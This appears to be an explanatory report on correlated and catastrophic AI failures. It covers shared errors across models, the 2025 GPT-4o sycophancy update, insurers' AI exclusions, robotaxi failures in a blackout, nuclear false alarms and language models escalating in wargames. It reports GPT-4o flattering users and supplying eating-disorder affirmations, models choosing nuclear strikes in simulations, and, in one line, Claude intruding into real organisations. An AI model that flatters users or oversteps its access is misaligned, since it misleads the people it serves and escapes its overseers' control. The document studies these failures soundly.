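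In experiments on three datasets, sharing training data reliably made systems more likely to fail the same people. Building systems on the same general-purpose model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it. Training only a small final layer led to more shared failures than retraining the whole model. Bommasani and colleagues point out that more than 700 companies, including over 30% of the Fortune 100, already relied on a single vendor of hiring tools, HireVue.

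### Do models from different companies make the same errors?

If different models made independent errors, a hospital or employer could protect itself by consulting several. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' errors are independent, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. The leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford University's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions.

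When two models on the Helm leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this agreement probably comes from wrong answers that would also mislead people. But more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

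Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any employer, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen independently at random. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable.

The pattern holds for much newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. The three models were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. The bracketed factor in the variance formula shows how little a second and third opinion add:

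effective number of independent models = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

In the same experiment, pairs of better models were both wrong less often, even though their errors were more correlated. If two models each have error rate p and their errors have correlation r, the chance that both are wrong is p² + r × p(1 − p). A group of weaker models had an error rate of 34% and a correlation of 0.20, so two of them would both be wrong about 16% of the time. Two of the three leading models, with an error rate of 8%, would both be wrong about 5% of the time. The higher correlation still makes agreement between models weaker evidence that they are right.

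Shared errors also limit how much voting among models can improve accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered questions about Colombian law wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

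In the worst case, every model is wrong at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 17 (5.2%). A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted that this would happen on only 2.3% of problems. Seventeen cases are too few for a precise estimate, but Chen also proves that these correlations can't determine how often all models fail together. So a buyer who checks that two models rarely err together learns little about the risk that all of them will.

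Some high correlations between models' errors are less worrying than they look. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. But when an event with a 10% chance happens, every well-informed forecaster will have given it a low probability, so their errors will be correlated even without a shared bias. On 500 practical calculations, *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 between five models' results. It concludes that the models' failures overlap only partly and that combining the models could help.

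### Are models becoming more alike?

The evidence on whether models are converging is mixed. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) examined three years of models and found that answers from different companies' models had become more alike in meaning, even when the prompt asked for original and unexpected uses of an object. However, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, applied 25 measures, including wording, structure and style, to models released between 2024 and 2026. The difference between models changed significantly on 21 of these measures and grew on 14 of those 21. Over the same period, each model's own answers became more repetitive.

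The results depend partly on how researchers measure similarity. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) criticises an influential study, which found strikingly similar answers across models, for not measuring how similar people's answers would be. Answers to the same question also tend to look alike on the usual measure even when they express different ideas.

These studies compare texts rather than errors. Two models could describe a treatment in very different words and recommend the same wrong dose, or use almost the same words and differ only in the dose.

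### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The company began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

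About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A change to one model therefore reached a huge population in about a day, and OpenAI reversed it within another four days.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had given a thumbs-up, and people often like answers that agree with them. OpenAI tried the new version on a small number of users before release, and they liked it. A larger trial would probably not have helped, because users' approval was part of the problem. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

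ChatGPT's flattery could be dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the model clearly had different goals from the ones OpenAI wanted. On that view, the model's behaviour was misalignment, although OpenAI's decision to release it was an honest human mistake.

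### Shared errors in medical advice

A patient who doubts one assistant's answer may ask another. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested groups of three models on clinical questions and looked for "synchronized failure", in which all three give the same wrong answer. Many of the groups' high-risk errors were unanimous. Synchronized failures were slightly more common on average when the models could consult retrieved documents. With those documents, a group of large, capable models had more synchronized failures than the average group.

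The study shows why a second opinion from another model may falsely reassure patients. A patient who gets the same answer three times has less reason to call a doctor, and a doctor who uses the same models may get that answer too. The study used test questions, so it doesn't show how often patients are harmed.

### Why insurers fear simultaneous claims

Insurance works because most customers don't have a loss in the same year. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 companies a policy that pays $1 million, and each company has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a claim each year. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year, and if the claims are independent, it will almost never pay more than $25 million. But if all the companies rely on one faulty AI model, the insurer could owe $10 billion at once.

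Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's malfunctioning AI agent. Tom's Hardware reports that he thinks it could not absorb a thousand losses at once from a failure at an AI provider. The insurer Chubb also warns its customers that AI errors repeat across transactions and may make losses more correlated. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 showed that ordinary software can cause many losses at once.

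Insurers have responded partly by excluding AI from their policies. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from a Washington think tank, describes several of the changes:

- The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy language for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies that took effect on 1 January 2026.
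- W.R. Berkley proposed excluding any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI.
- More than 60 property and casualty insurers applied to exclude AI from policies in 2026. By April, state regulators had reportedly approved over 80% of such requests.

AIG has an approved exclusion but has said it has no current plans to apply it. Chubb's approach is more relevant to correlated errors. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Chubb covers some AI risks but excludes "widespread" incidents in which one model's failure affects many clients.

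Even when an insurance policy covers AI, its wording may leave unclear how much the insurer must pay. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan note that losses from one systemic fault could count as a single claim or as many separate ones. Suppose a professional firm's faulty AI system costs 1,000 clients $100,000 each, and the firm's policy pays up to $10 million per claim after the firm has paid the first $50,000 of each claim. The insurer pays $10 million if the losses count as one claim, but $50 million if they count as 1,000 claims and the policy has no overall limit.

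The exclusions are weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely, because insurers have other reasons for them. Insurers lack data on AI losses, can't easily see how their customers use AI, and face a growing number of lawsuits over matters such as copyright and defamation. A simultaneous failure costing billions would be a disaster by the definition used here, but far from a mass catastrophe. CSIS proposes that the government cover the largest correlated losses, as it does for nuclear accidents and terrorism. Insurers could then cover smaller losses and require safeguards in return. If they refuse to cover AI at all, some companies may avoid risky uses, but others may go ahead without insurance or an insurer's safety checks.

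### One repair for everyone

Raghavan, who co-wrote the 2021 paper on the dangers of monoculture, has since defended monoculture against some of its critics. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared hiring algorithm leaves the same number of people without a job as a variety of algorithms would. An applicant whom one firm narrowly rejects may be the next firm's first choice, even if both use the same ranking. This argument doesn't carry over to medicine, where a wrong diagnosis for one patient doesn't give another patient a correct one.

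Bias may be easier to find and remove when outcomes depend directly on one algorithm than when they result from many algorithms interacting. This argument applies to other faults too. A shared model also concentrates the evidence of a fault. Suppose a fault leads 1 user in 10,000 to complain each day, and a company investigates after 20 complaints. If one model had a million users, its company would investigate on the first day. If 100 companies each had a model with 10,000 users and a similar fault, each would get about one complaint a day, start investigating after about 20 days, and then have to make its own repair.

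Hedden and Raghavan accept that different algorithms can together contain more information than a single algorithm of equal quality. They suggest combining several into one shared system but doubt whether this is practical. The failure of majority voting on Colombian law supports that doubt, at least for simple ways of combining models.

Users' situations also differ, which limits how many people a single error can harm. Wrong advice about a rare drug affects only those who take it, and users describe their symptoms in different ways, so the same model may mislead one and not another. Errors may have a tiny correlation across all users but a very high one within a group. For example, everyone who takes that drug might receive the same wrong dose.

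### Errors that outlast the repair

OpenAI could restore the earlier version of GPT-4o quickly, but it couldn't undo what users had already done. If 1 in 100,000 of the 500 million weekly users had acted on dangerous encouragement before the rollback, that would have been 5,000 people. If a coding model puts the same security flaw into 10,000 programs, correcting the model doesn't fix those programs. Each owner has to find and repair the flaw separately, and an attacker who finds it first can use it against all 10,000.

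Errors that take years to show could do much more harm. Users noticed the flattery within days because they could see it in the answers. They would not be able to see if the model's advice slightly raised their risk of heart disease, just as parents could not see the danger in the old infant-sleep advice.

Such an error would have to affect a very large number of people for a long time to become a mass catastrophe. If an assistant's advice raised the yearly risk of death by 1 in 1,000 for 100 million people, the advice would cause a million deaths in ten years. About a million people in a population that size normally die each year, so health statistics would probably show the 10% increase, though not its cause.

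AI companies also replace their models often, so the error would have to persist through many updates. It might persist if the new models learned from the same mistaken sources, or from answers that older models had written. Switching to a competitor's model would not help if that model had learned the same error.

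## How do AI systems perform in rare crises they were not trained for?

AI systems learn from examples, and they usually make more errors in situations that differ from those examples. Researchers call this difference distribution shift. Much of it is harmless. For example, a photo app that learned from daytime pictures may sort night-time ones badly. Crises are more dangerous because they create unfamiliar conditions just when the stakes are high and people have little time to check for errors. A blackout or an epidemic also affects every copy of a system in the region at once, so errors that would normally be scattered happen at the same time.

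### Why ordinary tests miss the problem

Suppose an AI system makes the wrong decision 0.1% of the time in ordinary situations but half the time in an emergency, and 1 situation in 10,000 is an emergency. Its overall error rate is

0.9999 × 0.001 + 0.0001 × 0.5 ≈ 0.00105

or 0.105%. A system that handled emergencies as well as everything else would score 0.1%, and few tests could tell the two apart. A random sample of 10,000 situations has a 37% chance of containing no emergency at all. By the rule of three, developers would need about 300 emergencies without a failure to show that the system fails in fewer than 1% of them, and a random sample would have to include about three million situations to contain that many.

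Emergencies also tend to cluster, so the extra errors could all fall on one bad day every 27 years.

### Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported to California's regulator that 829 of its driverless cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. (Waymo, 2026).

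The cars' software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But when uncertain, a car sometimes requested confirmation from a remote human assistant and waited for the answer before proceeding. This worked for the first few hours. Around 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level, answers slowed, and some cars stood still at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

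Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, when it had far fewer cars. By March 2026 it had 70 remote assistants for about 3,000 cars nationwide, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

Such an arrangement can fail suddenly. Suppose 70 assistants serve 700 cars and each request takes a minute, so they can answer 70 requests a minute. If each car drives for 20 minutes between requests, the assistants receive about 33 requests a minute and keep up easily. If a blackout cuts the driving time between requests to five minutes, they can't keep up. The 700 cars then share 70 answers a minute, so each car gets one only every ten minutes. It drives for five of those minutes and stands still for the other five, so at any moment half the fleet is blocking the road.

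Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. More than 96% of these ended when the car drove on by itself, and some were ordinary traffic delays. But a few had serious effects. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's emergency services, describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because a disabled Waymo was in its way. Other Waymos obstructed fire crews at two fires, including the one at the substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It warns that its records can't fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the blackout.

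Waymo has since given its cars information about blackouts, so that they ask staff for confirmation less often, and added an alert for staff when requests surge. These changes probably solve this problem, but partly by removing human checks. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that Waymo would not say when it would be able to respond faster. Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in the Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake. The blackout also disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and an earthquake could cut the cars off from their human assistants entirely.

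Waymo also says that its cars have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in San Francisco. If that is right, the fleet may well save lives overall, even if it makes a rare emergency worse.

### Other failures in 2026

A similar stoppage happened in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* reports that at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the road. Police reported no injuries, but local media said some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts the Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000 cars.

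The cause is less certain than in San Francisco. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, triggering a fallback that stopped each car where it was. It also reports several rear-end collisions, but gives no source for either claim. San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) reports that China suspended robotaxi authorisations for several months. A draft national standard would require cars to manage on their own when remote help fails.

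Waymo's other problems suggest that fixing a failure in one unusual situation doesn't always prevent similar failures later. In May 2026 it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. In November it paused service in San Francisco after several cars got stuck on flooded streets, according to Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June because their software had failed to recognise construction zones, but three of its cars drove into another one on 5 November. California then banned its driverless cars from freeways.

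### Prediction models in the pandemic

COVID-19 caused a much larger distribution shift, because it changed which patients came to hospital and what was wrong with them. Epic's sepsis tool relied partly on vital signs such as temperature and breathing rate, which COVID-19 also affects. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) found that the tool's daily alerts in 24 American hospitals rose by 43% in the first weeks of the pandemic, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the tool off in April 2020, though some of the extra alerts may have been correct, since COVID-19 can cause sepsis.

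Researchers also rushed to build new models for COVID-19. Michael Roberts and colleagues (2021) reviewed 62 studies of models that used chest X-rays or CT scans to diagnose the disease or predict its course, and judged none of the models fit for clinical use. Some researchers had taken their examples of patients without COVID-19 from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five, so a model could do well in tests by telling children from adults.

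Doctors could ignore a bad alert, which limited the harm. But in a crisis that is already killing many people, an error can cause a catastrophe by making the crisis somewhat worse. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. If faulty AI advice had increased that number by 7%, it would have caused about a million deaths, enough for a mass catastrophe. Governments around the world would have had to follow similar bad advice for that to happen. In 2020 their policies differed widely, which limited the reach of any one error and let researchers compare the results.

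### Does broad training make models less brittle?

Today's general-purpose models learn from far more varied data than a sepsis tool, so fewer situations should be completely new to them. Image recognition provides good evidence for this. In 2021 OpenAI compared CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, with a conventional classifier trained on a single collection of photographs. Both correctly identified 76% of new photographs from that collection. On sketches of the same kinds of object, the conventional classifier's accuracy fell to 25%, while CLIP's fell only to 60%.

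Some of this benefit can disappear when a company adapts a general model to a particular job. Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues found that training CLIP further on one dataset made it less robust to other kinds of images. Averaging the parameters of the original and retrained models recovered much of the loss.

Language models can also depend heavily on a familiar format. Suhana Bedi and colleagues (2025) took 68 medical exam questions and replaced the correct answer with "None of the other answers", which then became the right choice. The accuracy of six models fell by 9 to 38 percentage points. The two models that reasoned at length before answering lost the least, so newer models, which mostly do this, probably depend less on the format.

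Evidence from 2026 is still mixed. Most agents in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* coped with failed tools, but many had trouble with reworded requests. Claude's intrusions into real organisations may also have been a case of distribution shift, from simulated training environments to the live internet.

Broad training seems to help, but these tests change only one thing at a time. In a real crisis, several sources of information may fail together, and the remaining ones may contradict each other. People may also trust a general model in emergencies where they would never have used a narrow one.

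### What automation leaves to people

When an automatic system can't handle a situation, the usual plan is for a person to take over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why this often works badly. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to the operator, including emergencies that nobody planned for. But automation takes away the routine work that kept the operator in practice.

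Watching a machine is no substitute for operating it by hand. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. A good automatic system may also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large. The first operators of an automated plant can still draw on years of manual work, so the loss of skill may become obvious only after they retire. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need human help, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

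The crash of Air France Flight 447 on 1 June 2009 illustrates the problem. Ice crystals blocked the aircraft's airspeed probes over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected because the speed readings disagreed, according to the official report by France's air accident investigators (BEA, 2012). The readings were wrong for only about a minute, and the aircraft would probably have been safe if the pilots had kept its angle and engine power roughly steady. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

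The BEA found that the two pilots at the controls had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable speed readings there. The stall warning once sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned a stall. It later stopped because the measured speed was so low that the computer rejected the data. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Other crews had met the same probe fault and flown on safely, so such a handover often works.

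AI may have begun to weaken skills in medicine as well. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. When working without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes may explain part of the drop.

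### Would simulation and warnings help?

Simulators let people and AI systems practise handling emergencies that are too rare or dangerous to learn from as they happen, such as a pilot losing speed readings. But as Bainbridge pointed out, nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of, so operators also need general strategies for unfamiliar faults.

Developers must also simulate enough of the system to catch problems that involve many cars. A test with one Waymo car and one dark traffic light would have missed the shortage of remote assistants, which arose only when many cars requested help at once. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis blocked others, a problem that is hard to solve if the software treats each car as independent. San Francisco's agencies want companies to test their emergency plans in joint exercises with the city, which could reveal shortages that single-car tests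 miss. The agencies want stricter requirements for larger fleets.

A model can also signal when it is uncertain, so that a person can step in. Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues (2019) compared several ways of estimating a model's uncertainty and found that the estimates became less accurate as conditions moved further from the training data. Combining several separately trained models worked best. But even an accurate signal is useful only if someone can respond to it, and Waymo didn't have enough people to respond when its cars signaled their uncertainty.

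### When stopping is also dangerous

Many machines have a safe state, a condition in which they can wait without doing harm. A factory robot can freeze, and a car can usually pull over. In simple terms, a system should stop if

p × H > S

where p is the chance that continuing causes an accident, H is the harm from that accident, and S is the harm from stopping. Suppose p × H is 1 in some unit of harm. A single stopped car delays a few drivers, so S might be only 0.1, and the car should stop. If 200 cars have already stopped and the next one would block the last route to a hospital, S might be 5. The car should then drive on carefully, but software that considers only that car will stop it anyway.

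Some systems, such as ventilators and airliners in flight, can't safely stop when something goes wrong. The best fallback is often a simpler version of the same task. Pilots who lose their speed readings can hold a standard nose angle and engine power, and a ventilator can deliver breaths at a steady rate when its more complex controls fail.

Other decisions are harder to simplify. As a hurricane approaches, an AI system that advises a city on evacuation might report that it is too uncertain to make a recommendation. The mayor would still have to decide, and waiting may leave too little time to get people out. Leaders in a military crisis may face the same problem, with even less time.

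## Could an AI error lead to nuclear war?

Leaders may have only minutes to recognize that a report of a nuclear attack is false, and acting on it could kill millions of people. Even a few warheads on large cities could cause a mass catastrophe. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine after soot from burning cities blocked sunlight. Other scientists dispute how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere.

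As far as outsiders know, no country lets an AI system decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. But an AI error could still contribute to a launch in three ways:

- A warning system could report an attack that isn't happening.
- An AI adviser could mislead leaders in a real crisis, for example by misjudging how an opponent will react to a threat.
- An AI system in conventional forces or a cyber operation could strike something by mistake, and the other side could retaliate because it thinks the strike was deliberate.

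Governments reveal little about how much they use AI in nuclear systems. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, suggested using AI to automate data collection and share data faster with allies, according to War on the Rocks' *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024). ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with two former American officials, describes AI as "starting to creep into" command, control and early warning. Conventional forces are further ahead in adopting AI. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that armed forces have already used AI tools in the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East.

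### Attacks that never happened

The clearest evidence on false warnings comes from older computers. At about three in the morning on 9 November 1979, Colonel William Odom phoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to say that the Soviet Union had launched some 250 missiles at the United States. Brzezinski knew that Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He asked for confirmation, and Odom called back to report 2,200 missiles. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call the president, Odom phoned again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes this account from a memoir by Robert Gates, later the defence secretary.

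By then, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not on board. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, says it took six minutes to establish that satellite data did not confirm an attack.

Software that simulated an attack for a test somehow reached the live display at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that ran the warning system, and NORAD could not reproduce the fault. Press reports blamed a technician for loading a training tape into the wrong computer, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion.

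On 3 June 1980, a NORAD computer replaced some of the zeros with 2s in routine messages that normally reported "000" missiles, so the messages reported 2 missiles and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines, but commanders called off further action because the satellites and radars showed no missiles. Almost identical false data appeared three days later, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip, although NORAD could not get the chip to fail again in tests.

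The best-known Soviet false alarm came on 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov was monitoring the satellites that watched for American launches when his computers reported one missile and then four more. Tension was already extreme. Earlier that month the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner that strayed into its airspace, killing all 269 people on board (WGBH, *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77*, 2017).

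Petrov decided that the alarm was false, mainly because he thought the United States would start a war with a barrage, not five missiles, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. He also distrusted the satellite system, and ground radar later showed nothing unusual. A press account held by the National Security Archive says he could relax only after about 23 minutes, when the missiles should have landed. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds, as Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77* explains.

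Petrov's main argument would have failed in 1979, when American computers reported the kind of barrage he expected in a real attack. The Americans could dismiss their alarms because they had separate sensors to check.

### Why false alarms recur

After the 1980 false alarms, Defense Secretary Harold Brown warned President Carter that a malfunction might someday cause another false alarm. But he argued that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irreversible step.

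Scott Sagan was less confident in *The Limits of Safety*, his study of near misses in the American nuclear arsenal. He argued that false warnings were symptoms of deeper problems in the design of the command system, and that officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or one person's error, which made replacing the chip look like a complete repair. The 1979 failure, in which a simulated attack looked real to the people watching for one, had a close precedent in Sagan's evidence. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, radar operators in New Jersey were running a test tape of a missile attack from Cuba when a satellite appeared over the horizon, and they reported a missile heading towards Florida.

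Secrecy makes it harder to learn from such cases. The false warnings of the Cuban missile crisis were almost unknown for many years. Sagan also thought that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have been much more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis.

Every known false alarm has ended without a launch, but this is weak evidence that human safeguards work, because there have been few serious alarms. If there had been ten, each with an independent 26% chance of causing a launch, there would still have been about a 5% chance of no launch at all.

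### How much does an alarm prove?

Suppose a real attack has a 1 in a million chance of happening on a given day. A detector catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000. The probability that an alarm means an attack is

P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0098

or about 1%. The detector is very accurate, but attacks are so much rarer than its errors that about 99 alarms in 100 are false. Real detectors have sometimes been much worse. American systems gave at least five false alarms in the eight months from October 1979. One of them, which National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes, reported a submarine launch off Oregon and made Odom "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

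Further evidence can change the probability enormously. In this table, the second detector has the same accuracy as the first unless stated otherwise:

| Situation | Probability of a real attack |
|---|---|
| One alarm on an ordinary day | 1% |
| A second, independent detector also gives an alarm | 99% |
| A second, independent detector stays silent | 0.01% |
| A second detector gives an alarm, but it repeats one in ten of the first detector's false alarms | 9% |
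| One alarm in a crisis, when the daily chance of attack is 1 in 1,000 | 91% |

Two detectors are therefore much less useful if they make the same errors, as they might if the same AI model interpreted both the satellite images and the radar signals.

Leaders are right to take an alarm more seriously in a crisis, but in this example about one alarm in eleven would still be false. A crisis could also make false alarms more common, because forces move in ways that a warning system has rarely encountered.

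### Could AI reduce false alarms?

AI could make warning systems safer. It can combine data from many sources and identify objects quickly, so a good system might have recognised sunlight on clouds in 1983. In 1979 it might have detected within seconds that the missiles on the display did not appear on any sensor. It could also calculate the probabilities above without panic affecting the result.

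However, nobody has data from a real nuclear missile attack. Developers would have to rely on simulations and missile tests, which may differ from an attack in ways they don't anticipate.

Even a real reduction in false alarms might not reduce the risk of war by as much:

launches on false alarms per year = false alarms per year × P(launch | false alarm)

If AI made false alarms ten times rarer in the example, the chance that an alarm was real would rise from 1% to 9%, and leaders would have good reason to trust it more. But if they also became ten times as likely to launch in response to a false alarm, an accidental launch would be as likely as before. War on the Rocks therefore proposes that governments set a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch and assess the whole system, including the people in it, against that limit, as regulators do for civil nuclear safety. This is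 a sensible aim, but the probability that a leader would believe a false alarm is very hard to estimate.

### Language models in simulated crises

AI advice could be dangerous even if every sensor worked. Researchers have studied this mainly by having language models play national leaders. In an early experiment, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models of the time run invented nations (*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, 2024). Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

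In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in more detail. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose an action, from complete surrender to full nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

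Full nuclear war occurred three times in the games. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and a rule that simulated accidents changed it to full nuclear war. GPT-5.2 also escalated much more under a deadline, crossing the tactical nuclear threshold in all of its games with a deadline, compared with 17% of its open-ended games.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the most extensive newer study, found much less nuclear use. It gave eight models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers and making nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. The models recommended nuclear use or threats 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% of the time when advising the United States.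 Some of this difference could reflect the countries' real military strategies.

### Error, or a choice the game rewards?

Much of the escalation in Payne's games was probably deliberate, and the rules rewarded it. The side that escalated more gained territory, and a side with enough territory won the game. Full nuclear war counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn, whereas a real opponent might retaliate with surviving missiles. GPT-5.2's aggression helped it win 75% of the games with deadlines, but it lost every open-ended game.

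*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) uses a game with an even stronger incentive. Only one side has nuclear weapons, and launching them destroys the opponent and wins the game. A model that launches is playing correctly. But if it gave the same advice to a real government that wanted to avoid war, it would be pursuing the wrong goal, which is closer to misalignment than to a mistake.

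Other results look more like errors. In one of Payne's games, Claude was winning on the second-to-last turn. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude took this as a sign of weakness. Claude predicted that GPT-5.2 would go no further than a nuclear demonstration, and lost when GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic strike. Touchent found that, in the same scenario, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

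The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24% of them, the same model chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. Unless those options were about equally good, some of the advice must have been bad. But the most consistent model, Gemini, also recommended nuclear use most often.

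None of these experiments shows how often an AI adviser would cause a real leader to escalate. Payne's 21 games are too few to estimate rates precisely. Jensen and colleagues left out options such as consulting allies or asking for more information, and had no human answers for comparison. In an earlier wargame without nuclear options, models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

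### Accidents in conventional forces

An error could also start with a non-nuclear weapon. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) includes American air-defence incidents among its case studies. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. Its crew fired and killed both airmen.

The Tornado belonged to an ally, so nobody retaliated. A similar error against a Russian or Chinese aircraft would be more dangerous, but several other things would have to go wrong before anyone used a nuclear weapon. When the Soviet Union shot down the Korean airliner in 1983, many more people died and tensions were very high, but it did not start a war.

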